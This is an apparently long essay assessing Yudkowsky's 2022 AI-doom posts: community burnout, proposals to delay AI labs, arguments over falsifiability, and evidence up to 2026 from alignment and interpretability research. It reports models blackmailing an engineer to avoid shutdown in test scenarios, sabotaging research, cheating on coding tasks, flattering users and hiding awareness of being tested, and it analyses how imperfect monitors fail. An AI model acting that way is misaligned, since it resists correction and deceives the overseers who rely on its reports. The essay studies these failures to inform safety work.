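The closest thing to a measurement is a much later survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes. According to *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Fewer reported hopelessness or depression (29%) or fear of death (22%). The respondents chose to take part, and many did not work on AI. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 points on the 45% figure.

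These answers don't look much like fatalism. The most common complaint was being unable to stop working, which should be easy for someone who thinks their work can't matter. An experienced program manager quoted in the essay suggested that people struggle to take a break because they believe the stakes are so high.

Job insecurity may be a more ordinary explanation. Many people in AI safety move between short fellowships and temporary grants, as young academics do, and that would be stressful even for people who didn't expect the world to end. In a related discussion, one commenter compared the results with surveys of early-career academics, in which 26.5% had symptoms of a depressive disorder and 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The surveys asked different questions, so the exact figures aren't closely comparable.

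### Later advice on living with a high p(doom)

In a short guide from April 2022, Ruby mostly urged people to slow down. Ruby advised them to think through the arguments themselves, find their own way of living with the conclusion, and be gentle with themselves. Even those who expected AGI soonest thought it was years away, so nobody had to decide anything that week. Ruby also warned against political action by individuals, because one person can do something irreversible that affects everybody else. Ruby was inclined to agree with Yudkowsky about the odds, but wanted readers to know there was no consensus.

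Much advice followed, which Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* and added to a year later. The writer TurnTrout argued that people don't have to feel miserable just because they expect a miserable future. Anna Salamon, a longtime member of the community, thought AI was an emergency in one sense, but not one in which most people help by exhausting themselves now. Another writer compared a 2% risk of an AI apocalypse with the roughly 14% risk of dying of cancer, which most people live with without changing all their plans. That is sensible advice for someone who puts the risk at 2%, but it won't comfort a reader who believes Yudkowsky.

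Duncan Sabien and Gretta Duleba wrote a pair of essays about being "okay". Sabien suggested that people judge themselves by whether they did the best they could with what they had, so that the end of the world would still be terrible but would not make them feel like failures. This test resembles dying with dignity, except that Yudkowsky counts effort only if it improves humanity's odds. A person who works hard on a useless project can therefore pass Sabien's test and fail Yudkowsky's. This makes Sabien's test kinder but less useful for choosing a project.

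*Dying Outside, Part 2*, by Finney, More and Alexander, is a Secular Solstice speech about Hal Finney, a programmer dying of ALS, which gradually paralyzed him. He kept writing code with an eye tracker, at perhaps a fiftieth of his old speed, and said his life was very satisfying. The blogger Scott Alexander, who told the story, hated the "death with dignity" framing and officially thought humanity's chances were pretty good, but he also thought despair was a mistake in reasoning. In his view, someone who learns they will probably die in a few years should change their beliefs by the right amount, and most of what made life worth living yesterday will still be there tomorrow.

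In 2025 Ruby wrote a longer guide on the subject. Ruby stood by the earlier advice but, especially after becoming a parent, no longer thought it was a full answer to expecting the loss of everything. Ruby compared the situation to loving someone with a terminal illness, except that everyone has it, and recommended making room for grief without trying to escape it, while still getting as much as possible out of life. Ruby also thought people should keep working in case they were wrong, and tentatively suggested a 3% or 5% chance that things would turn out well.

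The guide also described two ways feelings can distort the estimate itself. Depression makes every prediction gloomier, so a person who becomes depressed because they expect doom may then expect it more strongly. People also dislike uncertainty, and may find it easier to accept certain doom than to keep hoping and hear more bad news. If Ruby is right, pessimists, like optimists, can deceive themselves for comfort, a possibility Yudkowsky did not discuss in the April post.

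Some of the most practical advice came from a climate activist who commented on the April post. The activist said some members of their movement were becoming too depressed to act, which threatened the whole campaign. The movement began to treat mental health as a solvable problem and asked members which useful activities they could sustain for another decade. The activist reported that this was working and that people did not need to be optimistic to keep going.

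### Whether pessimists should have opposed the AI companies

One reader asked whether people could help with the new strategy in any way besides independent alignment research. The question was reasonable, because Yudkowsky had told people not to panic, lie or pursue desperate schemes but had said little about what non-researchers should do.

About a week after the April post, another LessWrong user responded by proposing a "pessimistic containment strategy". The user compared AI development to Iran's nuclear program, which Israel has spent years trying to stop, and argued that people who really believed AGI would kill everyone should be trying to persuade the leading researchers to quit or to turn their organizations toward something else. The user had already tried this with some success on members of EleutherAI, an online group of AI researchers.

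The case for delay doesn't depend on solving alignment. If everyone is going to die, postponing their deaths by one hour gives eight billion people an extra hour each, or about 900,000 years of life. One critic doubted that such small delays were worth much, and thought the proposed measures would be costly and mostly symbolic. A longer delay would be worth more and would leave time for the unexpected good news that Yudkowsky wanted people to prepare for.

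Some commenters thought the plan would backfire. Researchers who felt attacked might dismiss the whole subject and ignore better arguments later. The people most easily persuaded to leave would be the ones who cared most about safety, which could leave AGI to those who cared least. The author replied that researchers' concern for alignment doesn't help much if they are speeding up the disaster. A researcher who became worried but stayed could still push the company toward safer work.

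Another commenter argued that stopping a few organizations would achieve little because thousands were working on AI. The author answered that only a few were making the important discoveries, and that few people could do such work. But the author agreed that delaying tactics would probably fail once it was common knowledge how to build AGI for $1 billion to $10 billion.

One supporter of the proposal had argued for years against calls for a ban. Governments had struggled to limit fossil fuels even with climate scientists nearly unanimous, and most recognized AI experts worked for the industry, so it seemed wiser to win the industry over than to antagonize it. The supporter changed their mind partly because they now expected AGI around 2030 instead of 2040, which left much less time for quiet persuasion.

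The April post supports the proposal more than Yudkowsky's warnings might suggest. He wrote that humanity would die with even more dignity if DeepMind and Anthropic understood the danger well enough to back off, although he expected Facebook to destroy the world soon afterwards. By his own measure, then, persuading those companies to stop was worth attempting. A clumsy attempt might do harm, but so might alignment research, which can help people build more powerful AI.

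*The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, another reply from April 2022, directed the criticism at MIRI. It argued that MIRI might have been right to continue with alignment, since that was what it was good at, but could have told everyone else that alignment didn't seem to be working and that they should try something different.

MIRI started asking for a halt to AI development in 2023. One LessWrong commenter, who thought MIRI was far too gloomy about the odds, described the campaign as "playing to the outs, or dying with dignity". Yudkowsky's pessimism was clearly compatible with action, but in April 2022 he gave most of his readers very little to do.

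## The posts read as unfalsifiable doom

Other critics objected that nothing could ever prove the 2022 posts wrong. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. LessWrong's *Falsifiability* gives the standard example, "All swans are white", which a black swan would refute. It is much less obvious what observation would count against Yudkowsky's main claim, that the first AI strong enough to kill everyone almost certainly would if people built it with anything like 2022 methods.

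People who call this claim unfalsifiable may mean that nobody can observe the catastrophe until it is too late to learn from it. They may instead mean that Yudkowsky's theory makes no distinctive predictions about the years before the catastrophe. Or they may be complaining that the theory's supporters seem to have an explanation for every piece of good news.

These problems don't always occur together. An astronomer who says that an asteroid will hit the Earth in ten years can't show anyone the impact yet. But the astronomer can say where the asteroid will appear next month, and has to admit a mistake if it isn't there.

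### Why good behavior settles so little

Yudkowsky's prediction is hard to test before the first critical try, because it was about AIs strong enough to kill everyone, and so far people have only been able to study weaker ones. A more moderate person might expect developers to find good enough alignment methods in time. Both would expect today's AIs to be mostly helpful, because developers train them to be helpful and because an AI that can't win has little reason to rebel. Even a long record of helpful behavior from a chatbot therefore gives neither person much reason to change their mind.

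Somebody could test the claim by building a superintelligence and seeing whether people survive. Yudkowsky wants to prevent that experiment above all others, and if he is right, nobody would survive to report the result.

A probability for something that happens only once is also hard to check. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who studied parish death records in 1662. Graunt calculated that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday, and anyone could repeat the calculation. p(doom) can't be checked this way because there are no records of many civilizations building superintelligence.

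Still, a single outcome is some evidence about a forecaster's judgment. If humanity survives, someone who put the chance of doom at 30% will have given survival 14 times as much probability as someone who put it at 95% (70% against 5%). Survival would therefore count heavily against Yudkowsky's view, but that evidence would come only after the danger had passed.

Whether a prediction is a useful test also depends on whom you are arguing with. One LessWrong reader imagined a dog sitting in a burning room. If the fire spreads, people who say it will kill the dog win the argument against those who expected it to go out, but not against those who expected it to spread and think the dog will live. Similarly, progress in AI has refuted many people who thought AGI was impossible in their lifetimes, but not those who expected AGI and thought it would be safe.

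### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. When you observe something, you multiply your odds of doom by how likely the observation was if doom is coming, divided by how likely it was if doom isn't:

odds after = odds before × P(observation if doom) / P(observation if no doom)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone puts the probability of doom at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. They think a new AI model has an 80% chance of behaving well if doom is coming and a 90% chance if it isn't. The model behaves well, so the odds fall to 19 × 0.8/0.9, or about 16.9, and the probability falls to about 94%. Ten such independent observations lower it to about 85%, and 25 lower it to about 50%.

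| Independent observations of good behavior | Good behavior 80% likely under doom, 90% otherwise | 90% likely either way | 50% likely under doom, 90% otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 94% | 95% | 91% |
| 10 | 85% | 95% | 5% |
| 25 | 50% | 95% | less than 0.1% |

If good behavior is equally likely whether or not the prediction of doom is true, no amount of it should change anyone's estimate. The prediction is then unfalsifiable, at least by this kind of evidence. The same applies to optimists, since someone who started with a 5% estimate of doom would also stay there.

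A million friendly conversations with one model are not independent evidence, because they all come from the same training process. If that process taught the model to hide its aims, all of the conversations could be friendly for that reason, so together they may count for little more than one observation.

Bad behavior is also evidence. In the first case in the table, a model has a 20% chance of behaving badly if doom is coming and a 10% chance otherwise. One bad result therefore doubles the odds of doom, raising its probability from 95% to about 97%, and cancels roughly six good results. But anyone who treats a chatbot's bad behavior as evidence of doom must also treat good behavior as at least slight evidence against it.

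TurnTrout made a similar argument about MIRI in a 2024 discussion. MIRI had grown more confident over the years, so it must have seen evidence that was more likely if its theory was true. Seeing the opposite should then have made it less confident, so the theory was falsifiable all along. TurnTrout found it strange that people sympathetic to MIRI usually denied this.

One commenter answered that people can also change their minds by thinking, as mathematicians do. Another had become more pessimistic mainly by seeing flaws in other people's reasons for hope, and predicted that the field would continue to lack a clear theory of alignment. That prediction could turn out to be wrong, but many moderates would have made it too.

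MIRI did report that evidence changed the minds of some of its staff, who became more pessimistic because of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By the same reasoning, they should have become more hopeful if the models had been disappointing. But the models were evidence about how easily someone could build AGI, and much weaker evidence about whether an AI's good behavior would last once it became dangerous.

### The critics' case

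In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023), a co-founder of the investment firm a16z, wrote about people who expect AI to kill everyone, some of whom wanted to ban its development. He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that danger was getting close. He said the usual answer was that he couldn't prove AI wouldn't kill everyone.

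Andreessen's questions are good, but his own position also seems hard to test. He wrote that AI is math and code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it isn't alive. If that is true by definition, nothing an AI does could count against it. Even an AI that copied itself to another computer to avoid deletion would still be code. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require AI to be alive, since he means only that it can pursue a goal the way a chess program tries to win.

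In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a much more detailed case on the website of their AI company, Mechanize. They were answering Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes much the same argument as the June list. They argued that a theory about current training methods should lead to testable predictions about current AI, and that without such predictions the theory was "functionally unfalsifiable". They said it would be unreasonable, though, to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof.

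In an online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares had listed six examples of AI behavior that they said fitted their theory of "alien drives". The examples included models that blackmailed people or let a person die in invented scenarios, a model that often cheated on coding tasks, chatbots that flattered users or fed their delusions, and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues replied that all of this was human behavior, since Hitler was a human being and people blackmail and flatter each other all the time. They added that AIs rarely behaved this way.

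This makes their charge less clear. If the six examples count against alien drives, then the theory is falsifiable, and Barnett and colleagues think it has failed a test. Their better complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept such results. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their book that friendly behavior tells us little about an AI's motives, because developers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues compared this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is possible but would be silly to believe without specific evidence.

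The comparison with a coworker who brings cookies leaves out the AI's training. Nobody has adjusted the coworker's brain thousands of times until they brought cookies, and people have long experience of what coworkers are like. But Barnett and colleagues are right that if friendliness is weak evidence of good motives, it can't be evidence of bad ones. The case for doom then needs other support, which Yudkowsky draws mostly from the comparison with evolution.

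Barnett and colleagues also rejected the comparison between evolution and gradient descent. Evolution can change only genes, which hold very little of what a person learns, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in a neural network. They thought gradient descent was more like the way a child learns from a culture, which usually gives the child the culture's values. One reader answered that engineers choose a fairly simple way of scoring the network, not the individual adjustments, and then see what comes out, so they may have less control than Barnett and colleagues suggest.

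Barnett and colleagues also doubted that humanity gets only one try. They pointed out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. They expected AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people could notice problems and fix them. If they are right, the theory will become easier to test, because AIs at that stage would have real opportunities to resist control but would not be able to kill everyone.

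Reviewers of the book had similar complaints. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* said that the authors made an extraordinary claim and offered thought experiments instead of extraordinary evidence. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, called their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence", meaning that they used facts when these helped their case and abstract reasoning otherwise. In her view, they cite the progress of current AI as evidence that superintelligence is coming, but deny that studying current AI can teach us how to make superintelligence safe.

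Collier's best example is the book's argument that AI is dangerous because engineers grow it instead of designing it. She pointed out that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would write AI by hand. If he would have been equally worried either way, the fact that engineers grow AI can't support his conclusion. The MIRI employee replied to her review that a grown AI would be even harder to align, but this reply works only if Yudkowsky would have been somewhat less worried about hand-written AI.

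Collier also gave an example of a distinctive prediction, Yudkowsky's earlier expectation that AI would pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. She thinks the past few years have already shown it to be wrong. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't depend on such a fast rise, but she didn't believe he could be so certain of doom without it. People can test the parts of a theory separately only if its supporters say beforehand which parts it depends on.

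In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) was more careful. He considered the book's thesis unproven because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a hostile AI would win, or what will happen before a hostile AI exists. He saw no good reason to expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and AIs strong enough to kill everyone. But he thought it was far too early for skeptics to declare victory.

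People can already study what happens beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks, so they didn't expect public alarm to help much. Kraus thought job losses, AI-assisted terrorism or other disruptions might lead governments to act. Each such event is a small test of who is right about governments, even if we learn nothing from it about superintelligence.

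### Predicting the end but not the middle

Barnett had made much the same complaint in 2024, in a comment on MIRI's communications strategy. He said Yudkowsky had answered such complaints by arguing that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way. MIRI's usual example is Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human. You can't predict its moves, but you can be confident it will win.

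Other readers offered more examples. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Chemists can often predict how a reaction will end even when they can't observe the stages in between.

Barnett accepted that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict, but said that nobody has the kind of strong evidence about AGI that chemists have about where reactions settle. He thought the chess comparison unjustifiably assumed that humanity and AI are two opponents in a game only one can win, when there may be many AIs that don't want to fight. An AI could also "win" by becoming richer than everyone else without killing anybody.

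Another reader thought that someone who knows how things will end can usually say something about what happens before then, as the astronomer with the asteroid can. Someone who predicts that a nuclear war would kill billions can explain how one bomb would kill many people. It would be reasonable to ask MIRI to name a few things that are more likely if its theory is true, though unfair to ask it to predict everything that happens before a catastrophe.

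MIRI earns credit for a prediction only if other people wouldn't have made it anyway. One reader argued that MIRI deserved no credit for foreseeing how modern AI systems would misbehave, because researchers had seen similar behavior before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles and collected rewards.

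Predictions must also be refutable, and a prediction that something is possible can't be refuted unless it comes with a date. A commenter found claims in the first post on MIRI's blog, from 2007, that an AI can make money, be charismatic, and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The commenter thought these claims had aged very well but were unfalsifiable. If the AI of 2025 had lacked charisma, MIRI could have said that a later AI would have it.

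### Whether optimists face the same demand

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought critics were misusing the idea of falsifiability. He argued that if two theories predict the same things until it is too late, neither side can use this to show that the other is wrong. He found the complaint especially frustrating because many people who had once said AGI wasn't coming now agreed that it was, but called the rest of MIRI's view unfalsifiable.

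Martin Randall, another commenter, answered that falsifiability isn't always symmetrical. He gave the example that if Jesus returned tomorrow, it would refute people who say he never will, but if he didn't, it wouldn't refute people who say he will return someday. Kokotajlo replied that each day without a return is still slight evidence against the believers. That is correct, but the evidence is very weak when they give no date. A day without disaster would be even weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who expects disaster only after people build an AI strong enough to cause it.

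Kokotajlo is right that confident optimists have to meet the same standard, because someone who puts p(doom) at 1% is also making a strong claim about an AI that doesn't exist yet. But his argument doesn't support an estimate of 95% over one of 30%, since someone at 30% can admit to being unsure and wait for better evidence.

He also suggested asking whether people try to make testable predictions or avoid them. He thought MIRI did better by that standard than most prominent voices on AI, though not as well as some others who worried about it. Barnett told Kokotajlo that he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed forecasts about the next few years. Kokotajlo thought something about as bad as extinction was more likely than not, so a very pessimistic person can still make many predictions that critics can check.

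In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, Yudkowsky (2024) replied to the demand for evidence with a story about a fraud. A spokesperson for an investment scheme says that every investor got back 144% of their money after two years, a return of 20% a year. He tells people to trust this record and ignore elaborate theories about the scheme's hidden finances. But a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money, has a perfect record until it collapses. Yudkowsky argued that expecting a good record to continue also relies on a theory.

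One reader complained that the story portrays optimists as swindlers and gives them an argument that few of them make. The story does show that a long run of good results can be poor evidence about the future. But investigators can detect a Ponzi scheme before it collapses, because they can check whether its operators ever bought the investments they describe, and they know of many earlier frauds. The closest equivalent for AI would be to look inside a model and identify its goals, so progress in interpretability matters a lot to this dispute.

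A commenter on a post by Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, made the related point that finding the evidence for doom unconvincing is not by itself a reason to think doom false. A lack of evidence counts against a theory only when the theory would lead you to expect some. Yudkowsky would expect little clear evidence before the first critical try, so the lack of it counts against his view less than his critics suppose, though it also gives nobody a reason to start with a 95% probability of doom.

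### Wei Dai's warning about credibility

Wei Dai warned that apparent progress on alignment, whether real or just good enough to fool most people, could destroy MIRI's credibility. People might then stop listening to MIRI and its allies about other dangers, such as humans not being wise enough to control a superintelligence even if it obeyed them.

The MIRI employee who replied accepted that people should trust MIRI less if its predictions were bad. The reader orthonormal thought people should then listen more to whoever had been right. The employee also said MIRI would rather argue directly against illusory progress and acknowledge real progress than switch to arguments that mattered less to it.

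This is a good answer if the progress is real, but it doesn't address fake progress. In that case, people would penalize MIRI even though it was right. If MIRI then called the progress illusory, it would sound just like a group explaining away good news, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was right.

The employee suggested that policymakers could rely on simpler facts: nobody has solved alignment, experts disagree about how to solve it, and many leading researchers see a serious chance that it won't be solved in time. These facts are much easier to check than a claim that a solution is generations away. But they support a much weaker conclusion, and a senator could accept all of them and still put p(doom) at 10%.

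MIRI was also wary of some of the other arguments Wei Dai had in mind. One reply warned that if governments worried mainly about the wrong people controlling AI, they might race to build it first.

### What would change MIRI's mind

MIRI's leaders and staff have named a few things that would change their views, or already have:

| Observation | Who said it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real, major progress on alignment | A MIRI employee | Less confidence in a shutdown as a strategy |
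| AI that people can easily use for concrete tasks, such as building nanotechnology | A reply to Wei Dai defending MIRI's priorities | The priority would be using that AI to stop others from destroying the world |
| Most researchers seeing in time that they must solve the hard parts of alignment | Soares | It would remove what he called the reason for his lost hope |
| More impressive language models than expected | MIRI | Some staff became more pessimistic |
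| A better public and political response than expected | MIRI | More hope for an international halt |

Soares didn't say how much more hopeful he would become, so the effect in the table is an inference from his reason for losing hope. The last two rows describe changes that had already happened by January 2024, and neither was about whether alignment methods work.

The first row is the most important, but it is also the least precise because people disagree about what counts as real progress. The LessWrong post *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* describes how the argument usually goes. Language models turned out to understand human values better than early alignment researchers expected, which sounds like good news. Pessimists reply that AGI will probably be very different, and the discussion trails off into details.

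MIRI admitted that its own plan for a halt had a similar difficulty, because regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to continue. Soares preferred enhancing human intelligence partly because it would be easier to tell whether that had worked.

A more useful commitment would name a test and a deadline. For example, MIRI could say it would halve its odds of doom if, by 2030, independent auditors could reliably find hidden goals that another team had trained into advanced models. An estimate of 95% would then fall only to about 90%, which is still extremely pessimistic, but critics would know what evidence to look for.

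## How the 2022 claims compare with results up to December 2026

Most of Yudkowsky's predictions were about AIs that nobody has built yet. But some of his 2022 claims were about how training works, what researchers could achieve and what companies would write down. By December 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence about those claims, nearly all of it from AIs too weak to kill everyone.

### The Olympiad bet

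The clearest result comes from a bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano, who disagreed about how smoothly AI would improve. In late 2021 they looked for an event to which they gave different probabilities, and they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which some of the world's best school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Christiano set out the terms in February 2022, shortly before the April post.

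Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to win a gold medal in it under the usual time limits. Christiano gave less than 8%, and less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem. He normally counted problem 6 as the hardest, but had a rule for using problem 3 instead, depending on which branches of mathematics the two came from.

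Yudkowsky and Christiano bet for credit rather than money. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold twice the probability Christiano had, so a win would earn him one bit, enough to double an observer's odds that he understood AI progress better. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about 0.13 bits, because his 92% probability of that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, and needed up to three days for some problems. In July 2025 AIs from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved all but problem 6 within the time limit and scored 35, enough for gold. DeepMind had solved the 2024 contest's problem 6, but too slowly, and under Christiano's rule problem 3 counted as the hardest that year. So Yudkowsky won the main bet, and Christiano's low estimate for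 the hardest problem held up.

One bit is a modest win, especially as Yudkowsky's stated figure left a large chance that no AI would win gold. The result fits his claim in the June list that "fast capability gains seem likely", but it is not evidence about whether people can align an AI that improves quickly.

### Whether imitating people is enough

In point 32 of the June list, Yudkowsky called it "hard and probably impossible" to train a powerful system entirely on imitating human words, which he thought were only a faint trace of the thinking behind them. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so language models have become powerful at mathematics, but their developers don't train them entirely by imitation.

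A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. If the model gives the actual next word a probability p, its penalty is −log p, so it does best by matching what people write. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

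A model trained only to imitate might solve a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts. To improve by further imitation, it needs somebody to write out more solutions. With reinforcement learning, it needs only a reliable way to check answers, because training can build on its one success. It can then try harder problems, including some that no person has solved, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis.

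Yudkowsky's claim about pure imitation is therefore still unresolved, and the way developers built these systems is fairly consistent with it. He also made an exception for a system strong enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", which would make the claim hard to refute. The proof does support point 1 of the list, that AI would not stop at human ability, at least in mathematics.

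He seems to have underrated words, though. Human writing gave models a good enough start for reinforcement learning to work, and for several years models did much of their difficult reasoning in sentences people could read. That may be changing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

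One danger of reinforcement learning is that a model may find ways to score well that its developers didn't intend. OpenAI's paper *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, therefore studied whether rewarding helpful behavior in some realistic situations improves a model's behavior elsewhere. Yudkowsky's argument depends most on this question.

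### Whether good behavior carries over to new situations

Yudkowsky's central claim was that "capabilities generalize further than alignment", meaning that an AI's abilities carry over to new conditions better than its good behavior does. Anthropic came across a small example when its Claude 4 models, in invented scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the problem to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, but in the blackmail tests it could read and send emails by itself. It was able to use the tools, but the good behavior it had learned in conversation didn't reliably carry over. Yudkowsky had predicted roughly this pattern, on a much larger scale.

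Kutasov and colleagues then tried to fix the behavior. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three invented scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
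| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in very similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed an AI refusing a temptation very like the one in the test, yet these examples helped only a little. Adding reasons for the refusals helped much more. The researchers got these reasons by telling the model that wrote the examples to think about honesty and established rules, and they removed this instruction before training on the examples.

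In the last row's examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The most surprising result is that training on them worked about as well as training on 28 times as much text about AIs facing their own dilemmas. It also improved results on a separate set of automated audits, while training on the similar scenarios did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

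In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs behaving well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted when the researchers applied reinforcement learning to similarly trained models. The stories were not about blackmail, so the models had learned something more general than a rule against it.

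These results count against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim, that good behavior is nearly certain to break down when conditions change. They support a weaker version, since good behavior often failed to carry over to new conditions until researchers found the right training. Even then it was inconsistent. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and after the constitution training, models still gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

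Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training after first training each on documents describing a different set of intended values. The models adopted different values. This supports one of Yudkowsky's main points, that examples of good behavior don't settle what values a model learns from them. It also helps his critics, because it shows that developers can influence those values by what they teach beforehand, and he had said that nobody knew any general way to do that.

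The evidence from the end of 2026 is less encouraging than the table. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Anthropic's smaller models, and said it remains to be seen whether their methods will keep working as models improve. They also measured only how far good behavior carried over. To test whether abilities carry over further than good behavior, researchers would have to measure both across the same change of conditions.

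### What interpretability can detect

In the April post, Yudkowsky thought interpretability might at best let somebody give a highly speculative warning that an AI was planning to deceive its operators. In June he wrote that people had "no idea what's actually going on inside the giant inscrutable matrices". People now have some idea, although their knowledge is still very incomplete.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). It has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. One part turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description. The other estimates the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both parts when the estimates are close to the original numbers, so the description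 has to contain information about them.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The training doesn't directly reward accurate explanations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

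Their findings complicate the optimists' case, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave well for that reason. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose main training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so the models could not have read about them. The models might still have guessed that such a dramatic story was a test.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that translate internal activity into text. That is considerably more than Yudkowsky expected from interpretability in April 2022. But Lindsey's team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The team has also shifted its main effort from fully explaining how neural networks work, which proved difficult, to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar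 change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Some researchers are still pursuing the larger goal. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. In the last layer of one early image model, researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons. After ordinary improvements to the design, they could interpret at least 99% of them. Cammarata calls the broader claim a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, people could understand each neuron and still miss a plan that depends on millions of them.

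How much an imperfect monitor helps also depends on what people do when it goes off. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of an AI's attempts to do serious harm, each independently. If the company shuts the AI down at the first alarm, the AI has a 10% chance of succeeding on its first attempt and gets no second attempt if it is caught. If the company keeps deciding that the evidence is unclear and lets the AI continue, the monitor has only a 35% chance of catching ten attempts in a row. In Yudkowsky's story in the April post, the managers keep deciding that the evidence is unclear and let the AI continue.

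There is little evidence about what managers would do in such a case. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an exchange in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named the delay of the company's Mythos model as one of several costly choices it had made for safety. Mowshowitz thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did in several of those cases. Delaying a model is also much easier than abandoning it when a competitor is close behind.

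Yudkowsky also argued that detecting a bad plan in one AI would not show anyone how to build a stronger AI that had no such plan. Anthropic's work on blackmail is a partial counterexample, because finding the cause led to a fix. But the researchers found the cause through training experiments rather than by reading the model's thoughts, and the model was too weak for the mistake to be fatal.

### Whether the field can make and recognize progress

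Yudkowsky wrote in point 38 that the field of AI safety "is not making real progress" and had no "recognition function" for telling real progress from noise. The first claim looks wrong if progress means reducing known kinds of bad behavior, but the second is harder to judge.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do some of this work. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten failures in other models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, an agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, checked its score on public tests and then tried to improve that score.

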